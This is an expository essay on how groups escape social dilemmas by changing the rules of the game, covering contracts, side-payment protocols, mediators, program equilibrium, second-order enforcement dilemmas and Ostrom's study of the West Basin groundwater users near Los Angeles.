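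Pettit is less hopeful about large groups. He begins by showing that unselfish people can be caught in a prisoner's dilemma too. If each suspect cares only about the other, the prosecutor can reverse the offer so that confessing shortens the other's sentence, and both will confess. The dilemma requires only that the suspects have different goals. Pettit finds this assumption more realistic than the model's picture of their circumstances, because people usually care about their reputations and future dealings as well. He therefore calls most two-person cases potential dilemmas and thinks actual ones are rare.

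Pettit argues that actual dilemmas are common in large groups because of the difference between a *free rider* and a *foul dealer*. Suppose ten players in the public goods game have one unit each, and the pot triples. If nine contribute and one doesn't, the nine get 2.7 each, whereas they would have 1 each if nobody contributed. They may resent the free rider, but they would each lose 1.7 if they all stopped contributing in protest, so Pettit thinks the threat to stop is not credible. A foul dealer leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated, as when someone keeps his weapons after everyone else in a violent community has destroyed theirs. Retaliation makes sense in that case, and the prospect of it can deter foul dealing.

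Pettit slightly overstates this. If each of the nine expects the other eight to stop cooperating, stopping is that player's best reply, so the threat can be part of an equilibrium. But the nine have an obvious reason to overlook one offender and carry on, and the next person tempted to hold back can see that. A rule that fines or expels the offender avoids this problem. The power to change the rules is therefore most useful in large groups, where repeated interaction helps least. Pettit expects the state will often have to choose among the rival ways of cooperating and enforce its choice. Demski thinks social norms may be enough once people have agreed.

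### When leaving out rule changes is harmless

Every usable model leaves out some moves, so it makes sense to check whether the missing ones would change the answer. The analyst fixes the question and the period it covers, lists the changes participants could make in that time, and compares the results with and without those changes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a third option, "neither". With the suspects' payoffs, a player who chooses it gets 0 whatever the other does. Against such a player, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2, so defecting is no longer dominant. But mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, because nobody has a reason to choose "neither". Leaving the option out of the model therefore affects whether defecting is best against every possible choice, but not the forecast of what the players will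 do. The option to walk away for 1.5, by contrast, eliminates that equilibrium and so changes the forecast. In experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes, people who could opt out earned more on average than people who had to play.

The same comparison works for the vote on a fine of 1.5. If running the fine costs each player 1.2, they do better without it, so they will get 1 each, as the base game predicts, even though they were free to change the rules. If it costs each player 0.2, they can get 1.8 each, and the base game's prediction may be badly wrong. It could still be right, because two players who each expect the other to vote no lose nothing by voting no themselves. An analyst who left out the vote when the fine costs 0.2 was therefore wrong to write that the players will defect rather than that they may.

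Usually nobody can solve the larger game, so the analyst has to check whether the people involved can talk to each other, whether they have time to work out a rule and some way to enforce it, and whether any similar group has done so before. The standard model, which holds the rules fixed, suits two suspects in separate cells who must decide by morning. It also suits an official who wants to know what would happen to a fishery if nobody changed anything, provided that the official does not mistake the answer for a forecast. For most other groups, the model's usefulness depends heavily on the period being studied. The fishers at Alanya took more than a decade to arrive at their lottery, so a model with fixed rules might have predicted their next season quite well but been useless for predicting the next twenty years.

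## What theory says when players can pay, commit or delegate

In the base game, both suspects defect. Game theorists have asked what happens if the players can first promise each other payments, hand their choices to a third party, or make their own choice depend on the other's. Each option creates a different, larger game.

### Contracts

A *contract*, in this literature, is a binding agreement that moves payoffs between players according to what each does. Suppose A and B agree that anyone who defects while the other cooperates must pay the cooperator t. If both do the same thing, nobody pays. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 3 − t and cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields t. Cooperation wins both comparisons once t exceeds 1. With t = 1.5 the game looks like this:

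| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A fine also had to exceed 1 to make cooperation dominant, but a fine reduces the pair's total payoff. When one player defects alone, a fine of 1.5 leaves the two with a total of 1.5, while the contract leaves them with 3.

If the contract takes effect only when both players sign, each can expect 2 with it and 1 without it. As with the vote on a fine, signing never leaves a player worse off, but both refusing to sign is also an equilibrium.

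### Promises that need no consent

People also make promises that nobody else has to accept, as when an employer offers to match its staff's gifts to charity. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied games in which every player can make such promises. The players first announce simultaneously what they will pay one another for each combination of actions. These promises are public and binding, and the players then choose their actions. Jackson and Wilkie found that the players often fail to reach an efficient result, even though contracting is free and everyone knows everything relevant. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, had expected people in this position to bargain their way to one.

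In the main example, two people can each contribute one unit to a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If each person promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, the payments cancel when both contribute. A lone contributor gets 1 instead of −1, and the other person gets 2 instead of 4. Contributing is then never worse than holding back, so the promises seem to solve the problem.

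But if B makes that promise, A can do better than to make the same one. Suppose A promises instead to pay B 1.1 for every unit that either of them contributes. With B's promise still in force, the payoffs become:

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **A does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by not contributing, whatever B does. Knowing this, B contributes, because B then gets 0.1 instead of nothing. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. A promises B money for A's own contribution because this cancels enough of the reward B offers that A is not tempted to contribute. B could do the same to A, so the matching promises are not an equilibrium. In this game every equilibrium is inefficient, and the players randomise over what to promise.

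The general result relies on Jackson and Wilkie's *solo payoff*, the most a player could secure if nobody else could make promises. In the example, A could keep almost 3 by paying B just over 1 to contribute alone. With two players, an outcome can survive only if each gets at least their solo payoff, and they cannot both get 3 when there is only 4 to share. The exact condition is slightly stricter, because it recalculates each player's solo payoff with the other's promises already in place, counting only the smallest promises that the outcome needs.

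For a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, this condition means that unilateral promises can support mutual cooperation if the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to at least as much as those of the lone defector and the lone cooperator. In the public-good example the sums are 2 + 0 and 4 − 1, so cooperation fails. In the suspects' table they are 2 + 1 and 3 + 0, so the condition just holds. There, each suspect can promise to pay 1 if they defect alone. If A tries to buy B's cooperation for 1.1 and then defects, A ends up with 1.9, less than the 2 from cooperating.

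Tewolde and colleagues therefore overstate Jackson and Wilkie's result when they say it shows that unilateral promises will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Under Jackson and Wilkie's condition, such promises can support cooperation with the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use. The public-good example differs because a partner's contribution is worth 4 to a free rider but only 3 to a contributor, so the free rider will pay to get it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner's cooperation is worth 2 to a suspect, whether that suspect cooperates or defects.

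The same temptation usually prevents two users of a commons from limiting their use, since each would like to pay the other to hold back while continuing to take a lot. Two firms that compete on price, however, can sustain a cartel at the monopoly price if each promises that, if it undercuts that price, it will pay its rival half the monopoly profit.

Jackson and Wilkie show that with three or more players, promises of payment can support any choice of actions that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the base game. A third player matters because it makes promises harder to cancel. Suppose A promises to pay every other player a large sum M if A defects. If B is the only other player, B can cancel the promise by offering M back. With a third player, A would owe 2M, so B would have to offer 2M while receiving only M. Two players can get the same benefit by bringing in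 an outsider to hold a deposit. The result for three or more players assumes that they do not coordinate their promises. If all but one of them did, they could undo that player's commitments, as B can in the two-player case.

Jackson and Wilkie suggest that where simple promises fail, institutions should emerge, such as bond-holders, binding adjudication and limits on which contracts people may write. They also mention that an agreement to share the total payoff equally, whatever happens, would be safe from later side deals. In the suspects' table, the contract with t = 1.5 splits the total this way. Neither player can then gain at the other's expense, so neither has a reason to tamper with the agreement, though both still have to sign it first.

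### Making promises in small steps

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, attribute the problem to promises large enough to change the players' incentives in a single move. In one of their examples, two drivers approach each other. If A swerves and B goes straight, A gets 1 and B gets 2, the highest total available. If A goes straight and B swerves, A gets 2 and B gets 0. They get 0 each if both swerve and −10 each if neither does. Now A promises to pay B 20 if A swerves and B goes straight. Going straight becomes A's dominant action, so B swerves, and A gets 2 instead of 1 without having to pay.

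One repair is to hold a vote after players make their promises, in which any player can cancel all of them and return to the base game. Geffner and colleagues regard this as unrealistic because it lets players void each other's binding contracts. They instead propose a process with many rounds. In each round, players can add promises to pay one another or to destroy some of their own payoff, up to a small cap per outcome. Everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to continue. As soon as anyone votes to stop, they play the game with the promises made so far.

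In the suspects' table, with a cap of 0.5, each player can promise in the first round to destroy 0.5 of their own payoff if they defect alone. A lone defector would then get 2.5. After a second round of the same promises, a lone defector would get 2, no more than by cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. The players stop there and cooperate, and nobody has to destroy anything. If either player promises something else before then, the other votes to stop and both defect. The cap keeps that threat credible because A would have to offer B more than 1 to cooperate while A defects, and B can end the process before the offer gets that high.

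Payments let the players share gains that fall mostly to one of them. In another example from Geffner and colleagues, acting together gives A 10 and B −3. Each gets 0 if neither acts and −2 if only one does. In each of six rounds, A promises B 1 more. This changes the payoffs from acting together to 4 for A and 3 for B, and then both act. If A tries to stop early with a smaller promise, B does not act, so A gains nothing.

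The method works for almost any finite game. Geffner and colleagues start from an equilibrium of the base game that would survive small changes in the payoffs. They prove that, with a suitable cap, the players can reach any division of the largest possible total payoff that gives each player more than the equilibrium does. If the players can destroy payoffs but not transfer them, they can still reach any outcome that is better for everyone.

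The starting equilibrium must be robust because players use it as a threat. Geffner and colleagues give an example in which both players get 5 in equilibrium but neither would lose anything by switching to another action. One of them can break that equilibrium with a tiny promise and force an outcome that pays 9 to the promiser and 2 to the other player. The other player would have been better off if nobody could make promises.

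Geffner and colleagues note that showing players can reach an outcome does not show that they will. For the two suspects, the theorem allows 2 each, but it also allows 2.9 for A and 1.1 for B, and the players may disagree about which to aim for. They suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split of the gains. The protocol also takes more rounds when the cap is smaller.

### Mediators

A *mediator* is a third party with a published plan, to which players may hand over their choice of action. Advice alone cannot help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so the mediator has to act for the players. Suppose the plan is to cooperate for both if both delegate, and otherwise to defect for anyone who has delegated. Each player now has three options:

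| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating directly. The same holds for B, so both delegating is an equilibrium. Delegating is also safe, because it yields as much as defecting when B cooperates or defects, and more when B delegates. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 1 by either defecting or delegating.

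The mediator's plan must be conditional. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, A would get 0 whenever A delegated and B defected, so delegating would be no better than cooperating in the base game.

The same reasoning makes the plan severe in larger groups. In the three-player public goods game, a mediator can contribute everyone's money if all three delegate and otherwise contribute nothing. If the other two delegate, a player gets 1.5 by delegating and 1 by refusing. If the mediator also contributed when only two delegated, the third could refuse and get 2. Pettit doubted that a large group would stop cooperating because of one free rider. A mediator removes this doubt because its published plan settles the response in advance. But if even one player refuses, out of stubbornness or by mistake, the whole group loses the gains from cooperating.

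### Programs that read each other

Players can also make their choices conditional on each other's without having a third party choose for them. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a game in which each player submits a computer program that chooses an action. Because programs are text, each can read the other before it acts. Each player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

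If A and B both submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium in which they cooperate even though they meet only once. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, because changing one cannot make the other cooperate.

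Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players and any game with finitely many actions. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force. Programs can therefore support any payoffs that the players can achieve by choosing their actions, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least this minimum. This result is very close to the folk theorem for repeated games and leaves the same wide choice of outcomes, but it needs no repetition. For example, the lopsided deal in which Alice cooperates two-thirds of the time and Bob always does is an equilibrium here too.

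*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) reaches a similar conclusion for two players who make conditional commitments. Such commitments can easily be circular. If A promises to do whatever B does and B promises to do whatever A does, the promises don't determine what either player does. The paper constructs a set of commitments that avoids this problem and can support every achievable payoff above the minimum. The commitments are voluntary, so either player can still play the original game without one.

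Requiring identical programs is a serious practical weakness. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds run by AI systems with public source code. Each fund prefers a local project, but both would do better if both gave to fight global warming. Their programs might well differ for innocent reasons, such as code for each fund's own causes, and programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would then defect. Each program could instead simulate the other, but if both start by doing so, neither will ever finish.

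Some proposed programs cooperate if they can prove that the other will. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a simpler program, which cooperates with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that action, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets 3 with a probability of 1 per cent and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.02, compared with 2 from cooperating. The two programs can be written differently as long as they behave suitably.

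### One theorem for several devices

Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem about contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation. If some combination of actions would give every player more than they get in an equilibrium of the game, each of the four devices can produce those higher payoffs in a *subgame perfect* equilibrium. This stricter kind of equilibrium requires the players' strategies to remain in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, even points they never expect to reach, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round.

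In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual defection, though both players would do better if they cooperated. The proof adapts grim trigger, with its threat of mutual defection, to each device. For mediators and contracts, Tewolde and colleagues add an earlier stage in which each player proposes an arrangement and all vote on the proposals, so the game includes the choice of the rule as well as its effects.

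The proof for the mediator works backwards from the last decision, whether to delegate. Each player plans to propose the mediator described above, vote only for it, delegate if it wins, and defect if anything else wins. If another proposal has won, everyone else will defect, so defecting is the best reply. If this mediator has won, everyone else will delegate, so delegating yields 2 and refusing yields at most 1. Each player can foresee these outcomes and so has good reason to propose this mediator and vote for it.

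The proof for contracts uses an agreement in which each player who cooperates collects a sum from every other player. With two players and a sum of 1.5, the payments cancel when both cooperate, which gives the contract table shown earlier. Once everyone has accepted the agreement, cooperation is dominant. If the players reject it or another proposal wins, they defect.

Reputation requires more information because players change partners every round. Each player starts in good standing and loses it by defecting when all of that round's partners are in good standing. Defecting against someone in bad standing carries no penalty. A player must therefore know whom a partner has defected against, and what those people had done before, to tell whether the defection was justified.

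Tewolde and colleagues make clear that the theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. Everyone defecting throughout and rejecting every contract is also a subgame perfect equilibrium.

The bad equilibrium is less convincing when there is only one contract and signing is free. A can never lose by signing, so even a slight hope that B will sign too is reason enough to sign. This argument is weaker when there are several contracts, because A and B might each turn down the equal contract in the hope of a better one. An analyst therefore cannot use the theorem to predict how often players will escape the dilemma. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments with AI agents, some devices worked much better than others.

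### What the devices take for granted

Each device replaces the assumption that players cannot change the game with assumptions about what they can rely on.

| Device | What must be binding | What must be visible | Must payoffs be transferable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The promised payments | What each player did | Yes |
| Mediator | The published plan and the decision to delegate | The plan, and to the mediator, who has delegated | No |
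| Programs | The submitted program's choice of action | The other player's program | No |

Jackson and Wilkie assume that promises bind. They mention that courts, reputation or deposits could enforce them, but don't model any of these. Delegation requires that the mediator follow the plan and that a player who has delegated a choice can't take it back and defect. When players act through programs, B must know that the program A has shown is the one that will act for A.

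A contract also requires a court or other third party that can see what the players did. If it catches a lone defector with probability q, the expected payment is qt, which must exceed 1. A payment of 1.5 therefore works only if the court catches more than two-thirds of lone defectors. A payment of 3 works if the court catches more than one-third and the defector can afford to pay.

Contracts also require the players to have something they can transfer. The calculations above assume that a payment is worth as much to the recipient as to the payer. But the suspects cannot transfer years in prison, and money may matter much more to one of them. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value to its owner, which would be worth less to anyone who received it. If a payment is worth only half as much to the recipient, then with t = 1.5 a lone cooperator gets 0.75, less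 than the 1 from joining the other player in defecting. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, but cooperation is no longer dominant. A mediator avoids this difficulty because it chooses among the outcomes already in the game, so the suspects might do better with a trusted lawyer who can speak for both of them.

Most of these results assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* points out that earlier work on mutually transparent programs neglected losses caused by private information. The joint action that costs B 3 shows how such losses arise. If A knows only that the cost to B is either 3 or 6, B has a reason to claim that it is 6. A may suspect a bluff and offer only 4. If the cost really is 6, B refuses, and the two lose an action that would have left them 4 better off in total. To avoid this, B needs a way to prove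 the true cost, so the paper adds a device that lets players commit to revealing private information on agreed conditions.

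## Why a rule that would help everyone may not be adopted

A contract, a mediator or a fine can let people escape a social dilemma, but the models that show this usually assume that the device is free or that the players have already agreed how to pay for it. In a real group, someone has to design the rule, persuade the others and pay for enforcement. This creates a *second-order dilemma*, because creating or enforcing a helpful rule takes effort and money but benefits even those who contribute nothing. Defenders of the pessimistic models can use this problem to make their best reply to Ostrom, which is that if herders will not graze fewer animals, there is little reason to expect them to set up and fund a system of fines.

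### Bates's criticism

In *Contra Contractarianism* (1988), the political scientist Robert Bates argued that the benefits of institutions explain why people want them but not why anyone supplies them. He was responding to scholars who saw institutions as a kind of contract that exists because it makes rational people better off. Ostrom quotes him at length in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*.

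Bates expected people to disagree about which arrangement to adopt even in an assurance game, where cooperation can sustain itself once people reach it. Several arrangements may work, and they may not reward everyone equally. Even if a new institution benefited everyone equally, he argued, it would still be a public good, and each person would prefer to enjoy it without helping to create it. The proposed solution is therefore "subject to the very incentive problems it is supposed to resolve".

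Enforcing a rule creates another free-rider problem. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Ostrom also quotes, asked why a selfish worker would shun colleagues who refuse to join a union, since that worker would bear the burden while all the members shared the benefit. The union could reward workers for shunning, but someone would have to provide the rewards, which is a third-order free-rider problem. Ostrom saw that these problems reinforce one another. People can't credibly promise to keep a rule unless someone monitors them, and nobody has a reason to propose a rule that others can't credibly promise to keep.

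Bates was puzzled that some groups do make their own rules. He looked for an answer in repeated games, where a little uncertainty about the other players' payoffs can make it worthwhile to signal a willingness to cooperate. In *The New Institutionalism*, Bates (2014) still objected that scholars tended to explain institutions by the purposes they serve, and he called for a better understanding of how people create them.

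His argument about free-riding depends on the second-order dilemma being at least as hard to solve as the original one, an assumption that Ostrom singled out. A small example shows when this is true.

### Five agents and an enforcement scheme

Suppose five agents would each gain 10 from a scheme to enforce a rule. The scheme needs two pledges of 7.5. An agent who pledges alone loses the money, and any pledge after the second adds nothing. Each agent's payoff depends on how many of the other four pledge:

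| Others who pledge | Payoff from pledging | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.5 | 0 |
| One | 2.5 | 0 |
| Two or more | 2.5 | 10 |

Pledging is better in the middle row and holding back is better in the other two, so neither action is dominant. Unless the agents randomise, the only equilibria are those in which nobody pledges or exactly two agents do. If nobody pledges, an agent who pledged alone would lose 7.5. If exactly two pledge, each of them gets 2.5 and would get 0 by withdrawing, because the scheme would collapse. The other three get 10 each and would get less by pledging. One pledge is not an equilibrium, because the lone pledger would do better by withdrawing. Three or more pledges are not an equilibrium either, because any one pledger could withdraw and get 10 instead of 2.5.

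Bates was right that such a group can get stuck without a rule. The agents face a coordination problem rather than another prisoner's dilemma, because they have to settle which of the ten possible pairs will pay. An agent gains by pledging only if the chance that exactly one other agent will pledge is above 75 per cent. If the other four decide independently and are all equally likely to pledge, that chance is at most about 42 per cent. Five identical agents who cannot communicate therefore have good reason not to pledge.

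Talking helps more here than in the prisoner's dilemma. If A and B say they will pay and the others say they won't, neither A nor B gains by breaking their word. A also has no reason to trick B into pledging, because B's pledge alone would not start the scheme.

The harder problem is that no agent wants to be one of the two who pay, since those two get 2.5 each while the other three get 10. If the agents announce final decisions one after another, the first three can refuse, knowing that the last two will then prefer to pay. Each agent therefore wants to be among the first three to commit to refusing. If refusals are not final, all five may wait for others to pay. Splitting the cost equally would give each agent 7, but three of the agents would rather have the 10 they get when others pay.

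Suppose the gain is still 10 and the pledge 7.5, but each pledge funds a fifth of the scheme, and each fifth is worth 2 to every agent. If all five pledge, each gets 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, compared with 0 if nobody does. But an agent who pledges gives up 7.5 and gets back only 2, so not pledging is better by 5.5 whatever the others do. Free-riding is dominant again, and the second-order dilemma is as hard as Bates supposed.

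A larger required pledge can also make free-riding dominant. If the original scheme needed two pledges of 12, no agent would pledge, because none would give up 12 to gain 10. The group would then miss a benefit of 50 that required pledges totaling only 24.

One person's contribution rarely changes the outcome in a large group. A union of 10,000 workers will not collapse if one of them stops paying dues, so each worker weighs the dues against their very small effect on the union's strength. The pessimistic argument is therefore much stronger for large groups that need many small contributions than for small groups in which one or two people can change the outcome.

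### Disagreement over which rule to adopt

People may all prefer some rule to none and still want different rules. Jack Knight, in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), made this conflict central to his theory of how institutions arise. His chapter *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Institutions* argues that if institutions affect who gets what, people will seek the rules that give them the largest share. He thought existing theories acknowledged such conflicts but concentrated on how self-interested actions might benefit everyone.

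Suppose two herders, A and B, are choosing between equal grazing shares and shares based on herd size. A has the larger herd and owns a second meadow, so A can manage fairly well without an agreement.

| | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shares by herd size | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| No rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A and B can each hold out for the rule they prefer, at the risk that the talks collapse. If A holds out, A gets 7 if B gives in and 4 if the talks fail. Equal shares would give A 5, so A does better by holding out as long as the risk of collapse is below 67 per cent. If B holds out, B gets 5 if A gives in and 0 if the talks fail. Giving in would give B 2, so B should hold out only if the risk is below 60 per cent. A can tolerate more risk and is therefore likely to get the rule it prefers, although that rule produces less in total than equal shares. If A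 had no second meadow and would get 0 without a rule, A should hold out only if the risk were below 29 per cent, and B would probably win equal shares.

*How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light* (2024), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, explains Knight's theory in terms of these "breakdown values", the payoffs people get if they fail to agree. Knight applied the idea to informal rules that disadvantage women. In many societies, a woman who refused to give way to a man could expect to end up much worse off than he would. Over many such encounters, both sides came to expect women to give way. Women followed the resulting rules because they expected to suffer for defying them, not necessarily because they thought the rules were fair. Explanations based on mutual benefit work best when people don't mind which rule they get, as with driving on the left or right, or when a breakdown would hurt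 both sides about equally.

According to Knight, a group may escape a social dilemma by adopting a poor rule that suits its strongest members. The herders could avoid this if B paid A to accept equal shares. For example, a payment of 2.5 would leave A with 7.5 and B with 2.5, which is better for both than A's rule.

Such payments are not always possible. In *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, Busch and Muthoo (2025) consider a landlord who also employs poor villagers and lends them money. Dividing his land among them would raise output but weaken his position when he bargained with them over wages and loans. Suppose that the land now yields 9 and could yield 10, and that the employment and lending together also yield 9 and could yield 10. The landlord gets 8 from each source, or 16 altogether. After a reform, the two sides would bargain over wages and loans as equals, so he would get 5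 from that source. Even if the villagers gave him all 10 from the land, he would have only 15, so he refuses the reform, although it would raise the combined total from 18 to 20.

The villagers might promise the landlord more of the later gains, but in this model nobody can enforce the promise, and the villagers are too poor to pay him in advance. If he were getting only 14 to begin with, the same reform could benefit both sides. Busch and Muthoo conclude that great inequality may prevent a useful change in the rules, but moderate inequality need not.

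Even equals may spend a long time bargaining. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that governments must nearly always bargain over the terms of a treaty before they can enforce one. When they expect to deal with each other for longer, a treaty is easier to enforce, as cooperation is for players who use grim trigger, but it can also be harder to agree on. Suppose government A would get 6 a year from its preferred treaty, 4 a year from B's, and nothing without a treaty. If the relationship will last two years, A gets 8 by accepting B's terms now and only 6 by winning its own terms after a year's delay. If it will last ten years, A gets 40 by accepting now and 54 by winning after a year. If B's payoffs mirror A's, both then have a reason to hold out.

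### Who guards the enforcer

A group that has agreed on a rule and paid someone to enforce it still needs that person to do the job. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). Some theorists argue that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement because no player gains by departing from it alone. Hurwicz objected that their models often include only legal moves. A player with no better legal move may still gain by stealing or offering a bribe. He called the game with both legal and illegal moves the "true game".

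Suppose the five agents hire a guard, and the job is worth 15 a year to him. An agent who could gain 4 by breaking the rule offers the guard 2 to look away. If he accepts, the guard and the agent each gain 2. If he would lose a year's employment for being caught, he does better to refuse when the chance of that is above about 13 per cent. But someone has to check on the guard, and the agent might bribe that person too, which could lead to an endless chain of guards.

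Hurwicz thought the chain could end in several ways. Some officials are honest, and he called them "intervenors" when they also had the power to discourage misconduct by others. Voters can remove corrupt supervisors. Officials can also have selfish reasons to enforce the law. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation. The arrests advanced those officials' careers.

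Hurwicz also imagined three guards who watch one another in a circle, much like Binmore's officials. This works if being watched makes each guard behave, which is a large assumption. Three guards who expect one another to take bribes and keep quiet may have little reason to report anyone. Voters also face a second-order dilemma, since learning whether an official is corrupt takes effort and one vote seldom changes an election. Hurwicz claimed only that enforcement is sometimes possible, and he gave Prohibition as an example of a law that was never effectively enforced.

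### Making the second-order dilemma easier

In reply, Ostrom questioned whether creating a rule requires one large expense, as Bates assumed. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes water users near Los Angeles who had been draining shared underground basins. They began with cheap steps, such as forming associations with modest dues and sharing the cost of technical studies. Each step brought them some benefit before they had to spend more, and they usually knew what others were doing when they acted.

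Suppose the five agents could first pay 1 for a study that is worth 1.5 to each of them. Any agent would gain by paying for it alone. If the findings reduced the price of each later pledge from 12 to 7.5, free-riding would no longer be dominant at the next step. This approach requires early steps that are useful in themselves or make later ones cheaper, but some projects, such as a dam, may be useless until they are finished. The water users also had outside help, including a state government that paid a third of the cost of taking disputes over water rights to court, so their success is weaker evidence about groups without such support.

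Some rules make monitoring easy, as the rotation of fishing sites did at Alanya. When irrigators take turns, the next person in line waits nearby and can see whether the current user runs over time. In the Spanish irrigation systems that Ostrom studied, guards kept part of the fines, which gave them a personal reason to look for offenders.

She also argued that people who monitor benefit by learning whether others are complying, and so whether they should keep complying themselves. This is a less convincing answer to Elster. Ostrom expected anyone who caught an offender to tell everyone else, so a user could often leave the monitoring to a neighbour and still learn what they found.

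Some people will punish free riders even at a cost to themselves, as participants did in experiments by Toshio Yamagishi and others. Ostrom (2000), in *Crowding out Citizenship*, argued from such evidence that groups include *conditional cooperators*, people willing to contribute as long as others do. Their preferences can turn a social dilemma into an assurance game. These cooperators still need some protection from people who would exploit them, so a modest penalty can reassure those who already want to comply.

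A group can further reassure its members by agreeing that a rule will take effect only if enough people accept it. In the original five-agent example, the scheme could refund a lone pledge, so an agent would lose nothing if no one else pledged. But each agent would still prefer that two others paid.

Requiring all five to accept, at a cost of 3 each, also removes that temptation, as the all-or-nothing refund did in the three-player public goods game. But it gives every agent a veto, which a stubborn or greedy one could use to demand a smaller share of the cost. Agents may also reject the rule by mistake. If each agent independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting, all five will accept 59 per cent of the time, but a group of fifty would all accept only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

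A lower threshold makes the scheme less fragile. If any four acceptances are enough, at 3.75 each, and each agent is still 90 per cent likely to accept, the scheme has a 92 per cent chance of passing. But an agent who expects the other four to accept can now get 10 by refusing, compared with 6.25 by joining them. If agents respond to that temptation, they will be less than 90 per cent likely to accept.

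## Field studies of groups that made their own rules

The groundwater users near Los Angeles faced most of the obstacles that theorists describe. They numbered in the hundreds, disagreed about terms, and could each profit by draining the shared supply. Ostrom and a fellow student, Louis Weschler, attended their meetings, read their internal memoranda and interviewed them while many of the rule changes were under way. The record therefore shows how the users changed their rules, which most case studies of older institutions cannot show.

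### The pumping race in West Basin

West Basin is an underground reservoir of sand and gravel beneath 170 square miles next to the Pacific. If pumpers take out more water than nature replaces, the water level drops below sea level and salt water moves in, ruining the wells nearest the shore first and eventually the whole basin.

California law encouraged people to overpump. A user gained rights by taking water continuously, and rivals could take whatever a cautious user left in the ground. Lawyers therefore advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend themselves in court later. A court-appointed referee found that users had been overdrawing the basin since 1920. By 1952 they were pumping 90,000 acre-feet a year, three times what the basin could sustain. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land with a foot of water.)

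Users of the smaller Raymond Basin, farther inland, had already agreed to pump less. The city of Pasadena, which pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined, sued them in 1937. The law was so unclear that a judge might have protected either the landowners or the water companies at the other group's expense. Failing to agree had previously led to more pumping, but now a judge would decide who lost, and nearly all the parties chose to share the cut in proportion to their past use.

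Agreement was harder to reach in West Basin, where the lawsuit involved about 500 parties, none of them dominant, and inland users could expect to keep their wells long after coastal users had lost theirs. But 19 producers pumped about 85 per cent of the water, so an agreement among relatively few could make a large difference. After a 1944 survey found salt water in wells all along the coast, the producers formed an association, and in 1945 three of them went to court.

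The referee recommended cutting pumping to 30,000 acre-feet, which even supporters of a cut thought too severe. The association asked a committee of six lawyers and five engineers to find a better plan. The engineers judged that producers could cut pumping by 25 to 30 per cent without serious economic harm. The committee proposed rights based on 1949 pumping, which it put at 63,728 acre-feet, or 29 per cent below the current level.

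Nobody who signed the agreement had to cut back until holders of 80 per cent of these rights had signed. By November 1954 holders of 82.5 per cent had signed, and water levels rose almost as soon as the agreement took effect.

The city of Hawthorne refused to sign the agreement. By 1960 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet more than its share, and the water beneath it stood 30 to 40 feet lower than in the surrounding area. Pettit expected large groups to tolerate a lone free rider, and the other producers did keep to the agreement. But a court's final judgment in 1961 also bound producers that had not signed, and Hawthorne cut its pumping after losing an appeal.

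An official called the watermaster checked the meters and sent every party an annual list of what each had pumped. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its allocation for a couple of years, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to the company's activities, and it soon complied. Some 35 years after the first agreement, Ostrom found that violations had been insignificant.

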